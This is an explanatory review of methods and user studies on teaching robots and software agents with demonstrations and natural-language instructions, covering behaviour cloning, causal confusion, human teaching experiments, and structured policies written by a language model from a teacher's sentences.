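# Teaching agents with demonstrations and natural-language instructions: methods for non-experts and what user studies show

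## Why demonstrations from non-experts are often not enough

Learning from demonstration, or imitation learning, gives a robot or a software agent a skill without programming. A person performs the task, a computer records it, and a learning algorithm fits the agent's behaviour to the recording. Engineers have used the approach for driving, household chores and robot arms that handle objects on a table. Laypeople, meaning people with little or no experience of developing AI, can also give demonstrations, since almost anyone can show how to make coffee even if they can't write the control software. However, agents that learn from laypeople's demonstrations often fail when conditions change a little, so some researchers let the teacher add words to the demonstrations.

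### Policies, demonstrations and behaviour cloning

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. In a racing game, the agent might observe the car's speed, its heading and the position of the next stretch of road, then choose three numbers for steering, gas and brake. A demonstration is a recording of a person doing the task, stored as an observation and an action for each moment. An instruction is a written or spoken statement by the teacher about how to do the task, such as "slow down before turns".

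Behaviour cloning trains a policy to reproduce the demonstrated action for each demonstrated observation. Zhu, Oh and Simmons (2026), in *InterPReT*, a study in which 34 people taught an agent to drive, write the objective like this:

$$\hat{\Theta} = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{(s,a)\in D} \lVert a - \pi_{\Theta}(s) \rVert$$

$D$ is the set of demonstrations, $s$ an observation, $a$ the action the person took, and $\pi_{\Theta}(s)$ the action the policy would take with its adjustable numbers $\Theta$. The bars stand for the distance between the two actions. If the driver steered by 0.3 and the policy's output is 0.1, that moment adds 0.2 to the total, leaving gas and brake aside. Training adjusts $\Theta$ to make the total as small as possible. The total measures only how closely the policy matches the driver at the recorded moments, not whether the car stays on the road or finishes the lap.

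The policy is usually a generic neural network such as a multilayer perceptron, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Such a policy is unstructured because its inner parts have no assigned meaning and, before training, any input can influence any action. The main alternative is a structured policy, whose parts represent named quantities such as a target speed.

### How copying goes wrong

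Suppose the teacher always kept to the middle of the road. The cloned policy steers slightly too little in a bend, and the car ends up half a metre to the right, where no demonstration has been recorded. The policy's output there is little better than a guess, so the next error tends to be larger, and the car may end up on the grass even though the average error on the recorded data was tiny. Researchers call this distribution shift, because the policy's actions lead to different situations from those the teacher's actions produced in the training data. A skilled teacher doesn't prevent the problem, because a driver who never drifts never shows how to recover. In the best-known remedy, a procedure called DAgger, an expert supplies the right action for situations that a half-trained policy has reached, so the expert must stay available throughout training.

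Causal confusion is a subtler failure, in which the policy comes to depend on something that accompanied the teacher's actions but did not cause them. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate it with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes, so the light and braking coincide almost perfectly in the recordings. A policy whose input includes the dashboard can reach a low training error by braking only when the light is on. When that policy drives the car, the light stays off until the car brakes, so nothing triggers it to start braking. With the dashboard masked out, the same network has to rely on cues such as a pedestrian ahead, and it drives well.

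The extra information made the driving worse, and de Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments. They added a small symbol showing the player's previous action to the screen of several Atari games. In Pong, the policy trained with the symbol matched unseen demonstrations better than the policy trained without it, but scored lower when it played the game. They also reprint another group's results from a near-photorealistic driving game, in which a policy with access to the car's past positions predicted the expert's actions better than one without, but collided about twice as often (6.49 against 3.38 on the study's measure). Testing a model on held-back data, the usual check in machine learning, can therefore favour the policy that performs worse.

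In a kitchen example from *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), a person teaches a robot arm to fetch a coffee cup, and the cup stands next to a bowl in every demonstration. The recordings fit "go to the cup" and "go to the spot beside the bowl" equally well. When Dai and colleagues tried existing methods on this task, the robot could learn to rely on the bowl and fail once someone took it away. More demonstrations with the bowl in place would not help, because the teacher has to vary the right thing, in this case the cup's position relative to the bowl. The number of possible explanations also grows quickly: $n$ observed features give $2^n$ candidate sets of causes, which is more than a million for twenty features. *GABRIL* (2025), which uses a person's gaze to reduce causal confusion, still describes the problem as common.

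The quality of the demonstrations can also be a problem, because behaviour cloning fits whatever the person did. If a novice driver brakes late and clips the grass at the same bend on every lap, the policy learns to clip the grass too. *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Sena and Howard, 2019) repeats an earlier survey's list of what poor teaching produces: situations that nobody demonstrated, unsuccessful demonstrations and ambiguous ones. Ambiguity can do harm even when each demonstration is fine in itself. If a teacher passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, the compromise that keeps the total distance to both routes small may lead straight into the obstacle.

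### What is harder for a layperson

Experts face all of these problems too, but laypeople also have to cope with unfamiliar controls. In *GELLO*, Wu, Shentu and colleagues (2023) asked 12 volunteers without professional training in remote control to operate a pair of robot arms with three devices, after five minutes of practice on each. The five tasks ranged from putting a hat on a rack to plugging in a USB cable. The volunteers succeeded in 92% of attempts with GELLO, a small replica of the robot arm that the user moves by hand, compared with 72% with virtual-reality controllers and 63% with 3D mice. Since the people and tasks were the same, the device alone made a difference of almost thirty percentage points. With the two less successful devices, the robot's arms often hit each other, apparently because the operators watched only the grippers. Wu and colleagues also timed the same tasks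 done with bare hands, as a lower bound. Zhu, Oh and Simmons cite this work for the estimate that everyday tasks take laypeople four to seven times as long with an unfamiliar device.

Some of this handicap disappears quickly with practice. In *Mobile ALOHA*, Fu, Zhao and Finn (2024) had eight people operate a two-armed mobile robot that was new to them. Over five attempts, their average time fell from 46 to 28 seconds for wiping up spilled wine and from 75 to 36 seconds for using a cabinet, which is close to an expert's speed. However, the participants were computer science graduate students, half of them with some experience of remote control, and a faster time does not necessarily mean a better demonstration. Still, difficulty with the controls looks like the easiest part of the problem to fix.

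Knowing which demonstrations would help is harder, because the teacher cannot see what the agent has learned. In Sena and Howard's model of teaching, the teacher watches a few attempts by the robot, forms a belief about everything it can and cannot do, and chooses the next demonstration based on that belief. The attempts cover a tiny share of the possible situations, so the belief is often wrong, and the teacher then repeats what the robot can already do or leaves out what it cannot. In two experiments, with 30 and 36 participants, feedback based on this model improved teaching efficiency by roughly 169 to 180% relative to unguided teaching.

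Other studies also found that training helps novices teach robots. *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills* (2021) reports that training 32 novice teachers cut the error in the skill the robot learned by up to 66.5%. In *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill*, Yuqing Zhu, Sun and Howard (2024) found that training improved novices' teaching ability by 78.83% on average, and by 63.69% on skills the training had not included. *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) also found that guidance carried over to new tasks. The novices in these studies largely lacked an understanding of the learner, which they could gain quickly.

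Training the teacher without changing the learning method is a serious alternative to adding language instructions. However, somebody must provide the training before the teaching can start, and much of the evidence concerns simple motor skills. Training also doesn't remove the ambiguity. A well-trained teacher will know to move the bowl if they realize it could cause confusion, but the recording still contains only what the teacher did.

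Non-experts must also decide when to stop giving demonstrations. An agent that completes a clean lap from the starting line may still fail when it starts at an odd angle, and a low training error doesn't guarantee that it can do either. Stopping too early produces a fragile agent, but recording large amounts of data takes time and is tiring.

### What words can add, and what they leave out

Recordings of demonstrations can leave out information the learner needs. *PLOW* (Allen, Chambers and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a person following the rule "if A then B else C". Each recording shows either B or C, but never the condition A. Even with many recordings, the learner has to search the entire context of the demonstration for what might have determined the choice. A teacher who talks while working will often mention the condition.

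A short sentence can do the same for the examples above. "Brake when there is a corner or a pedestrian ahead" excludes the dashboard light, and "pick up the cup" excludes the bowl. Words can also cover situations that the teacher never showed. One participant in the *InterPReT* study wrote, "If on the edge of the track, move over". This explains how to recover from drift, which is missing from recordings of a driver who stays in the middle, without anyone having to drive towards the grass.

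Exact quantities are hard to put into words. Zhu (2026) observes in *Structured Policies for Efficient Knowledge-Guided Learning from Humans* that experts, and for everyday tasks laypeople too, can explain the general idea fairly easily but struggle to give detailed instructions where actions vary continuously. "Slow down before the corner" leaves open how much to slow down, how far ahead to begin and how hard to press the brake. Most drivers could not say, because they do it by feel, but a recorded demonstration contains the numbers for every moment. Dai and colleagues note that people also find it hard to describe subconscious visual cues and complicated constraints on movement. Language can also be ambiguous. Yu and Mooney (2022) point out in *Using Both Demonstrations and Language Instructions to Efficiently Learn Robotic Tasks* that people describe similar tasks in very different terms,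 skip steps that seem obvious and mention things that do not matter.

This suggests using the teacher's words to identify what matters and the demonstrations to determine how much. Zhu, Oh and Simmons acknowledge a limit of this approach in their own system, where the demonstrations determine all the adjustable numbers. A teacher who says "go fast" while driving slowly therefore ends up with a slow agent. The instructions help in interpreting an imperfect demonstration, but they do not enable the agent to outperform it.

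### History: from narrated demonstrations to language models

Combining demonstrations with language dates back at least to 2007, when PLOW learned web browser tasks, such as finding hotels near an address, from a single demonstration that the user narrated along the way. The program parsed each sentence and matched it with the corresponding click or typing. Small grammatical cues were important. "An address" signalled an input that would change from one use to the next, and "the zip code" referred back to the address already mentioned. "Hotels" was a constant when the user also typed that exact word into a search box. A single recording without narration cannot reliably distinguish these cases.

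For repeated steps, PLOW tried the step on the remaining items and let the user correct the result. *Demonstration of PLOW* (2007), by the same group, includes a sample session in which the user highlights one article's title in a list of search results. PLOW tries to find the other titles, the user rejects its attempt and highlights a second title, and PLOW works out the list again.

In August 2006, independent evaluators tested PLOW alongside three other task-learning systems. Sixteen people had one working day to teach any of ten new tasks with whichever system they liked. They built 55 task models, 30 of them with PLOW, and the PLOW models had the highest average score, 2.2 out of 4. The result favours narration but does not isolate its effect, because the other systems differed from PLOW in many other ways (one required detailed knowledge of the code behind web pages) and participants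 chose which system to use for each task. Allen and colleagues acknowledged that nobody found any of the systems easy. Participants averaged only just over three tasks each in the full day, partly because of software faults and partly because they could not easily confirm what the program had understood.

Later work used neural networks that take an instruction as an additional input and learn how to use it from large sets of expert demonstrations. In most of these systems, the user specified a new task with either words or a demonstration, but Yu and Mooney's DeL-TaCo took both at once. Their test bed was a simulated robot arm with 300 pick-and-place tasks, in scenes with three objects and two containers. If a demonstration shows a cup going into a red container at the front left, the instruction clarifies whether that container was chosen because it is red, at the front or on the left.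 The instruction may also name an object that the policy has not seen in training, and the demonstration then shows which object it is.

Yu and Mooney trained a policy on 198 tasks, with 200 demonstrations of each, and tested it on the other 102. Given one demonstration and one instruction per new task, it succeeded 25.8% of the time, compared with 20.8% for a version given only the demonstration and 17.1% for one given only the instruction. The demonstration-only version matched the combined one after additional training on about 50 more demonstrations per task. Yu and Mooney conclude that the instruction was roughly as useful as those extra demonstrations.

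That equivalence between demonstrations and instructions comes from this one benchmark. The gap is five percentage points, with standard deviations of two to three points. Success was low throughout, and even a policy trained directly on the test tasks succeeded 69.3% of the time. More importantly for non-experts, a script produced the demonstrations and a template produced the instructions, so no person taught the robot. The experiment is decent evidence that demonstrations and instructions complement each other, but it didn't test whether laypeople can make use of that.

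Both systems also needed extensive preparation before anyone could use them. PLOW relied on a purpose-built parser, a dictionary and a formal catalogue of concepts, and DeL-TaCo on some 40,000 recorded demonstrations. Large language models removed much of this work because they can turn an everyday sentence into working code and fill in steps that the speaker left out. In *InterPReT*, if a teacher types only "try to stay in the middle of the road", the language model works out which measurements of the road ahead should affect the steering, and writes a program whose numbers are then adjusted to fit the demonstrations. The parts that the model fills in are a new source of error, because they are assumptions that the teacher never stated and that may not fit the demonstrations. Dai and colleagues use the teacher's words differently, to filter what the robot's camera sees.

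## Deciding what to show and what to say

A teacher who can use both demonstrations and words has to decide which to use for each piece of knowledge. Some of the best evidence on this choice comes from psychology experiments in which people taught other people. Human learners can follow both demonstrations and ordinary sentences, so these experiments compare the two without depending on a particular robot's software.

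### Complicated rules are easier to put into words

In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) paired strangers online for ten rounds of a teaching game. The learner moved a character around a screen with five objects in each corner and had eight seconds to collect good ones. Each object was worth +1 or −1, but only the teacher could see which. After each round, the teacher either sent chat messages, to which the learner could not reply, or replayed the level while the learner watched.

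There were eight kinds of object, each blue or pink, square or triangular, and filled or hollow. In the easiest condition, a single feature decided an object's value, so all blue objects might be good. The intermediate rule combined two features, as in "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes", and the hardest used all three. The complexity of these rules is 1, 4 and 6 by a standard measure, the length of the shortest logical formula for the rule. At the end, the learners stated the value of each of the eight kinds.

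In the 208 pairs who finished (416 people), chat conveyed the rule better than demonstration, and its lead grew with complexity. Sumers and colleagues fitted a model of this form:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + 0.38\,m - 0.29\,(c-3.67) + 0.11\,m\,(c-3.67)$$

Here $p$ is the chance that a learner gets one kind of object right, $m$ is +1 for chat and −1 for demonstration, and $c$ is the complexity of the rule. The difference between chat and demonstration is therefore $2 \times (0.38 + 0.11(c-3.67))$ in log odds. Compared with demonstration, chat multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 1.2 for the simplest rule, 2.3 for the intermediate rule and 3.6 for the hardest. The advantage of chat was small for "blue is good" and much larger when learners had to combine features.

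Learners who had only demonstrations also tended to settle on a rule simpler than the true one. If the teacher collected mostly triangles, the learner might decide that all triangles were good and everything else was bad. The statistical evidence for this tendency is weak (p = 0.045), but the mistake is worrying because a simplified rule drops the exceptions.

To find out why language won, Sumers and colleagues ran the game again with 284 pairs, using only the two easier levels. Some teachers saw which objects were good and where they were, but not their colour, shape or fill. In the chat condition, these teachers resorted to messages such as "top left the top 2 are negative", which are little use on the next level, where the objects are in different places. Their learners learned much less, while hiding the features made little difference to demonstration (the interaction was 0.34 in log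 odds, p < 0.001). Even with the simplest rule, these chat pairs scored lower over the ten rounds than pairs using demonstrations. One teacher typed out the value of every object in every round, so chat could still convey the information, but almost nobody else did this.

Language worked better because teachers could name the features the rule was about. Most demonstrators played as well as they could, and 75% of their demonstrations reached the highest possible score. They found teaching easy, but at the intermediate level their learners found the game hard, whereas chat teachers and their learners agreed about how difficult it was. People who teach by demonstration may therefore not realize that a learner is struggling.

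### When the teacher cannot see what the learner sees

An earlier version of the game had already shown this weakness of language. In *Show or Tell?*, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) used objects worth between −10 and 10 points. Circles gained points, squares lost points and triangles were worth nothing, while colour determined how many points a circle or square gained or lost. Some teachers saw the learner's display next to the point values, and others saw only the values.

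| Who played | Mean final score |
|---|---|
| Chat, teacher sees the learner's display | 100 |
| Demonstration, teacher sees the learner's display | 98 |
| Chat, teacher sees only the values | 59 |
| Demonstration, teacher sees only the values | 105 |
| Learner alone, no teacher | 59 |
| Player who sees the values directly | 168 |

The results come from 164 pairs and 111 people who played alone. When the teachers could not see colours and shapes, learners who received their chat messages did no better on average than learners without a teacher. Demonstrators did not need to know what the learner saw, because the learner could watch them collect an object and note its colour and shape.

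With a shared view, chat and demonstration worked equally well in the 2020 comparison, but chat worked better in the 2023 one. One likely reason is that the earlier comparison used the score, and a learner can score well with a rough rule such as "collect circles". When Sumers and colleagues used learners' choices to estimate what they valued, those taught by demonstration had a stronger general preference for circles. Only those taught by chat with a shared view gave the right weight to the most valuable combination, such as pink circles. Chat conveyed precise information, but only about what teachers thought to mention. Many named the best objects straight away but did not say until much later, if at all, that triangles were worthless.

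Someone teaching a robot is often like the teachers who saw only the values. They may say "the red container" to a system whose inputs include the container's position but not its colour, and they cannot tell that the description is useless. Sumers and colleagues suggest starting with demonstrations to convey the general behaviour, then giving specific verbal corrections.

### Simulated teachers and learners

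Human language comes with thousands of ready-made concepts, which might fully explain its advantage over demonstrations. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (Yu, Goodman and Mu, 2023) tested this with pairs of neural networks that started with no language. The teacher network received the point value of each colour and shape, and the student network had to pick the best of three objects. In the language condition, the teacher sent ten symbols from a vocabulary of 80, whose meanings the two networks had to develop during training. In the demonstration condition, it sent two examples of a choice among three objects.

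Yu and colleagues made the task harder by increasing the colours and shapes from three of each to six, which raised the number of ways to assign the points from 36 to 518,400. With three of each, demonstration worked better in situations that had not appeared in training, because the language pairs had fitted their code too closely to the few cases available. As the task grew, demonstration got steadily worse, while language dropped only slightly at six. Two examples cover less of a larger task, but a message meaning roughly "red and blue are good" remains useful.

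They also varied what they call the teacher's competence by training on between 5% and 70% of the possible point assignments. At 5%, students taught by demonstration did no better than chance, while students taught by language stayed well above it, even though their teacher used only two different messages. This looks encouraging for non-experts, but the comparison with them is loose because the teacher and student networks trained together, so scarce data handicapped both. A layperson who drives badly also has a different problem from a network that has seen few examples.

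*Enhancing Agent Communication and Learning through Action and Language* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2023) compares orders of teaching, using a simulated robot that learns to stack three cubes. It reports the area under the robot's learning curve, which is larger when the robot learns faster. With a naive teacher, who chose demonstrations without considering whether the learner could tell their goal, the area was 28.8 for demonstrations alone and 28.3 for instructions alone. Demonstrations followed by instructions gave 34.3, and the reverse order gave 31.2. With a teacher trained to make the goal clear and a learner trained to expect this, demonstrations alone reached 35.7, and adding instructions afterwards raised the area only to 36.2. If this carries over to people, instructions help most when demonstrations are ambiguous, as laypeople's often are.

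### What changes when the learner is a machine

The experiments on people probably overstate how well demonstrations and language would work with a machine. Human learners already knew how to move the game character and only had to learn which objects to collect. A robot often has to learn the movement as well, and a sentence conveys little of that. People also ignore features they consider irrelevant, whereas a cloned policy can come to depend on a dashboard light. The simulated networks avoid some of these differences, but their "language" is a private code that is little like what a driver or a cook would type.

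People also read intentions into a demonstration, and demonstrators count on this. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026; first presented in 2016) had 58 people cross a grid on which some tile colours were safe and others cost points. Half played only for points. The rest knew that another person would watch their route and have to apply what they learned to a new grid. These teachers crossed a greater variety of safe tiles and returned to earlier tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the other group.

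Ho and colleagues model the choice of route like this:

$$P_{\text{show}}(j \mid R) = \frac{P_{\text{obs}}(R \mid j)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{j'} P_{\text{obs}}(R \mid j')^{\alpha}}$$

$R$ stands for the true rewards, here which colours are safe, and $j$ for a route. $P_{\text{obs}}(R \mid j)$ is how strongly an observer who assumed the player was only trying to play well would believe in $R$ after seeing the route. The number $\alpha$ sets how strongly the teacher favours informative routes. The observer learns little about orange from a direct walk over white tiles, which are always safe. A detour over an orange tile would be foolish if orange tiles lost the player points, so it is good evidence that orange is safe.

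Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards that a demonstrator seems to be pursuing. A standard algorithm of this kind recovered the true rewards more accurately from the teachers' routes than from the players'. Behaviour cloning would presumably do worse with the teachers' routes, because it would copy the detours. Ho and colleagues did not test that, but if so, "make your demonstration as clear as possible" can be good or bad advice depending on the algorithm. For a system that clones behaviour, the teacher should perform the task as the agent should perform it and put the explanation into words.

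### Teaching a robot by dialogue or by demonstration

The pilot study *Interactive Task Learning for Social Robots* compared demonstration with instruction on a working robot. Tyshka and Louie asked 16 native English speakers to teach the talking robot six hotel concierge jobs, from checking guests in to recommending restaurants. Everyone used both methods, with the order balanced across participants. The analysis covers 14 people because the system failed for the other two.

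In the dialogue condition, the robot asked what to do next and turned each answer into part of a behaviour tree, a branching plan of steps and conditions. In the demonstration condition, the participant played the concierge while a researcher played the guest, following the participant's script. The robot later chose its lines by finding the recorded moment that best matched the guest's latest words and its own previous line. Each participant then played a guest with the robots the previous participant had taught. Two coders, who didn't know how each robot had been taught, judged whether its actions were appropriate.

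| Measure | Dialogue | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate actions | 47.6% | 39.3% |
| Appropriate actions, ignoring speech-recognition errors | 54.5% | 60.8% |
| Trust in the robot | 64.3% | 70.4% |
| Workload for the teacher | 55.5% | 46.8% |
| Participants who preferred it | 5 | 9 |

The differences in trust and workload were not statistically significant, and the performance figures are imprecise because only 14 people took part. Dialogue had better raw figures because the robot repeated each instruction back, so teachers noticed and corrected misheard words. People who preferred demonstration mostly said it was easier. Programming experience did not correlate with performance or attitudes in either condition. Tyshka and Louie think this suggests that teachers struggled mainly because they misjudged what the robot knew.

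The best demonstrators acted out a realistic range of guests, left pauses between turns and checked the transcript for misheard words. The typical failure was to leave out a case. Many participants had the concierge ask "would you like to check in?", acted out a guest who said yes and never showed what to do if the guest said no. This did not happen in the dialogue condition because the robot asked about the alternative. (Dialogue systems can help simply by asking the question that the teacher forgot.)

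Successful dialogue teachers used conditions well, worked out which phrasings the robot understood, and tried a new phrasing when one failed. Others repeated the same correction up to seven times. The most common problem was accidental ordering. A teacher would explain check-in and then hotel amenities, and the robot would talk about amenities only right after a guest had asked about check-in. Some teachers also answered "listen for a response" when the robot asked for the next step, and the robot then asked how to listen for a response. The language models in this system were weak by 2026 standards, so today's models would probably avoid that mistake. The ordering problem seems harder to fix, because the teacher's sentences leave open whether one task depends on another.

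Tyshka and Louie propose that people teach the task by demonstration and then use dialogue to fix misheard words and clarify the order. Sumers and colleagues made a similar recommendation based on a very different experiment.

### What people do when they can choose

When people are free to choose, they mix demonstrations with instructions. In *Human Natural Instruction of a Simulated Electronic Student*, Kaochar, Torres Peralta and colleagues (2011) let people teach what they believed was a computer program but was actually controlled by a hidden person. This setup shows how people would teach a capable machine, without the limits of existing ones.

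In a pilot with six pairs and unrestricted typing, the teachers constantly switched between giving steps, defining terms, stating rules and commenting on the result. They said things like "this is a red block" in the middle of explaining how to build a wall, and used "block", "box" and "cube" for the same thing. In another pilot, with five pairs and a small physical robot, the teachers adapted to the student's replies. If the robot could not answer, they gave it step-by-step instructions, much as a programmer would. If it could say even "yes", "no" or "I didn't understand", they asked it questions and tested it. They also gave more complex instructions after it succeeded and simpler ones after it failed.

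In the main study, 12 people taught a simulated drone to tell cargo boats from fishing boats and measure the cargo boats' radiation. They could demonstrate procedures, label examples or give feedback, using a happy face for approval and a frowning face for disapproval. They spread demonstrations and labelled examples evenly over the session, but gave 7.5% of their feedback in the first third, 30% in the second and 62.5% in the last. Kaochar and colleagues conclude that people used feedback mainly to fine-tune behaviour they had already taught in other ways.

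That pattern may depend on the task. In *Uncovering Patterns in Humans that Teach Robots through Demonstrations and Feedback*, 58 people taught a simulated arm to reach for targets. They could give only a limited amount of demonstrations and feedback, and they tended to give feedback earlier than demonstrations. In another study by the drone group, *Towards Understanding How Humans Teach Robots* (2011), the styles of 44 teachers varied considerably.

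This freedom makes teaching harder for the learning system to interpret. *Challenges to decoding the intention behind natural instruction* (2011), also based on 44 untrained teachers, reports that people only implied some instructions, gave procedures without a clear beginning or end, and mixed tests with feedback and new material. A system that asks for demonstrations and instructions separately avoids many of these problems, but teaching this way is less natural.

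### How to give the demonstration

The device a teacher uses to demonstrate a task affects the result. *GELLO* had already shown large differences between remote controls, and *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) also tested kinesthetic teaching, in which the teacher holds the robot and moves it directly. Eight people taught a robot arm three tasks in three ways: by moving it directly, with a joystick, and with sensor-tracked hand gestures. They recorded 168 demonstrations, and the robot replayed nearly all of them at least three times. The table gives the share of successful replays and the average length of a demonstration.

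| Device | Picking up a peg | Touching a point with a probe | Wrapping a cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding the arm | 88.0%, 17 s | 83.0%, 20 s | 58.1%, 24 s |
| Joystick | 99.2%, 26 s | 80.3%, 39 s | 53.1%, 65 s |
| Hand gestures | 92.7%, 38 s | 72.2%, 42 s | 48.8%, 75 s |

Guiding the arm was fastest on every task and most successful on the two that needed careful orientation. All participants called it the easiest method, though two preferred gestures overall. The joystick was most successful on the peg task, which mostly required moving straight down. Good demonstrators seemed to plan the whole task before moving, while others hesitated, reoriented the gripper repeatedly or forgot the final step.

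Replay is a lenient test because the robot repeats a recording in the same conditions in which it was made. Vanc and colleagues did not train a policy on the demonstrations, so it is unclear whether the device that gives the best replays also gives the best training data. They also had very few participants, only eight. Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues may provide evidence from outside the laboratory. In *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026), they plan to have carers of older adults teach a pair of robot arms by hand over up to three visits to a home, but they have no results yet.

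A teacher can also produce demonstrations by typing alone. In *Talk Through It*, Winge, Imdieke and colleagues (2024) first trained a simulated robot arm on 1,400 scripted examples of basic commands. "Move left" meant 10 cm, "move a tiny bit left" meant 1 cm, and "move in front of the broom" depended on the camera images. The user types these commands one after another until the robot has, for example, swept up some dirt. The system records the sequence as a demonstration of "sweep the dirt into the dustpan". The robot trains on ten demonstrations of each new skill, which the user can then call with a single command in longer tasks.

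Across 14 skills, the resulting policy succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 23% for a policy trained on ten scripted demonstrations of each skill. Only the first policy had also practised the basic commands, so the comparison does not show that typed demonstrations are better than scripted ones. Winge and colleagues report no study with outside users, so how laypeople would cope is unknown. The method works less well for movements that are hard to describe. The robot reached the correct position 87% of the time on average, but only 36% of the time for tap handles, which sit at angles that are awkward to put into words.

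In *Talk Through It*, users direct the robot with words instead of a joystick. They say where it should move but not why, so the recording is as ambiguous as any other demonstration. A user who wants the robot to sweep up dirt but leave a dropped earring still has to say so separately.

### Choosing a channel

The table below applies these findings to five kinds of knowledge. The evidence is strongest for exceptions and motions. No experiment here tested all five with the same people and the same learner, so the other rows are partly inferred.

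| Kind of knowledge | Better channel | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold, such as when to brake | Words if the teacher knows the number; otherwise words to name the quantity and demonstrations to set it | Learners in the 2020 game of Sumers and colleagues missed finer differences in value when they had only demonstrations. Zhu observes that people struggle to describe continuous actions in detail. |
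| A goal, such as which container to use | A demonstration, plus a sentence if it fits several goals | Yu and Mooney's robot did best with both. The simulated learner of Caselles-Dupré and colleagues gained little from added instructions when the demonstrations made the goal clear. |
| An exception, such as what to do at the edge of the track | Words | In the 2023 game of Sumers and colleagues, demonstrations led learners to oversimplify. Tyshka and Louie saw teachers forget to demonstrate the guest who says no. |
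| A motion, such as turning a tap | A demonstration, by guiding the arm if that is safe | Guiding was fastest in all three tasks of Vanc and colleagues. Typed commands did badly on tap handles for Winge and colleagues. |
| A reason, such as braking because of a pedestrian | Words that refer to something the agent can observe | Allen and colleagues point out that a recording omits the condition behind a choice. Chat failed in both games of Sumers and colleagues when teachers could not see the relevant features. |

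## Turning instructions into the structure of a policy

A structured policy has parts that stand for concepts such as "a corner ahead" or "a safe speed", and the links between these parts determine what the policy can learn from the demonstrations. There is no obvious way to build a teacher's sentence about corners into a generic neural network, which lacks such parts.

### Variables, operations, links and weights

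In *InterPReT*, Zhu and colleagues define a structured policy as $\langle V, P, E, \Theta \rangle$, where

- $V$ is a set of variables. They include what the agent observes (its current speed), what it does (gas, brake and steering) and latent variables, which lie in between (a target speed).
- $P$ is a set of operations, such as adding two numbers or replacing a negative number with zero.
- $E$ is a set of links. Each link runs from a variable to an operation or from an operation to a variable.
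- $\Theta$ gives every link a weight, which is an adjustable number.

The links have a direction and never form a loop, so a computer can start with the observations and reach the actions in one pass. Values move through the policy like this:

$$e_{\text{out}} = \Theta_e \cdot x_{\text{out}} \qquad p_{\text{out}} = p(e_{1,\text{out}}, e_{2,\text{out}}, \dots) \qquad v_{\text{out}} = e_{v,\text{out}}$$

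A link $e$ that starts at $x$ multiplies the value of $x$ by the link's weight. An operation $p$ combines the values that arrive on its incoming links. Every variable $v$ that is not an observation has exactly one incoming link, $e_v$, which supplies its value.

A variable connects only to what it depends on, so the number of links grows roughly in proportion to the number of variables. A generic network has many more links. The generic network in *InterPReT* has 58 inputs, 80 units in its middle layer and three outputs, for a total of 58 × 80 + 80 × 3 = 4,880 links.

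### A policy that holds a steady speed

The smallest example in the paper compares the car's speed with a target of 60. The policy presses the gas if the car is too slow and the brake if it is too fast. At a speed of 40, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The constant 1 passes along a link with weight 60, so the target speed is 60.
2. The current speed passes along a link with weight −1. Adding it to the target gives a gap of 60 − 40 = 20.
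3. On the way to the gas, the gap passes through a ReLU, an operation that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The 20 survives, and the last link multiplies it by its weight.
4. On the way to the brake, the gap changes sign before it reaches another ReLU. The −20 becomes zero, so the car does not brake.

The published diagram gives the last weights as 0.1 and the resulting gas as 0.2. Both cannot be right, because 20 × 0.1 is 2.0, which is twice the maximum for the gas pedal. A weight of 0.01 does give 0.2. With that correction, the whole policy is

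$$\text{gas} = 0.01 \times \max(0,\ 60 - \text{speed}) \qquad \text{brake} = 0.01 \times \max(0,\ \text{speed} - 60)$$

Now suppose that a teacher types "Desired speed is 70", as one participant in the study did. The language model might write a policy of this form with 70 as the initial target. The teacher then drives, and the recording contains two moments, with gas of 0.2 at speed 40 and gas of 0.1 at speed 50. Training has to find a weight $w$ and a target $T$ that satisfy

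$$0.2 = w\,(T - 40) \qquad 0.1 = w\,(T - 50)$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.1 = 10$w$, so $w$ = 0.01 and $T$ = 60. With a target of 70, no single weight fits both moments, because the first would need 0.2/30 ≈ 0.0067 and the second 0.1/20 = 0.005. The policy has a target speed because of the instruction, and the value of that speed comes from the driving.

The car is below the target at both recorded speeds, so the brake's ReLU gives zero. The brake weight therefore doesn't affect the training error, and it keeps its initial value from the language model. If the car later rolls down a hill at 90, it will brake even though nobody demonstrated braking, but how hard it brakes depends on that untrained value. The teacher's words can extend a policy to new situations, but the demonstrations set only the numbers that affect the policy's output in the situations they cover.

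### From a typed sentence to a line of code

Zhu and colleagues used GPT-5 mini, a small language model from OpenAI, to write the policies. Their prompt takes it through four steps:

1. List the variables, including those that the instructions only imply.
2. Describe the policy in plain English, filling in what the teacher left out.
3. Plan the links. The language model puts the variables in the order of calculation, lists what each one depends on, and notes whether it rises or falls with each of these. It also chooses the operation that joins them.
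4. Write the policy as a program in PyTorch, a software library for building and training neural networks.

Without the planning step, the language model could leave links out of the code, according to *Sample-Efficient Behavior Cloning Using General Domain Knowledge* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2025), an earlier paper about expert teachers.

From the instruction "try to stay in the middle of the road", GPT-5 mini produced a steering formula that, with its initial weights, amounts to

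$$\text{steer} = 0.30\,\bar{x} - 0.40\,\bar{\theta} - 0.20\,h$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the car's average sideways offset from the next stretches of road, positive when the car is left of centre; $\bar{\theta}$ is the road's average direction relative to the car, positive when the road bends left; and $h$ is the car's heading. Positive steering means turning right. A car halfway between the centre and the left edge has an offset of 0.1, so on a straight road the offset term adds 0.03, a gentle turn back towards the middle. Training then adjusts the three weights to match how sharply the teacher corrects.

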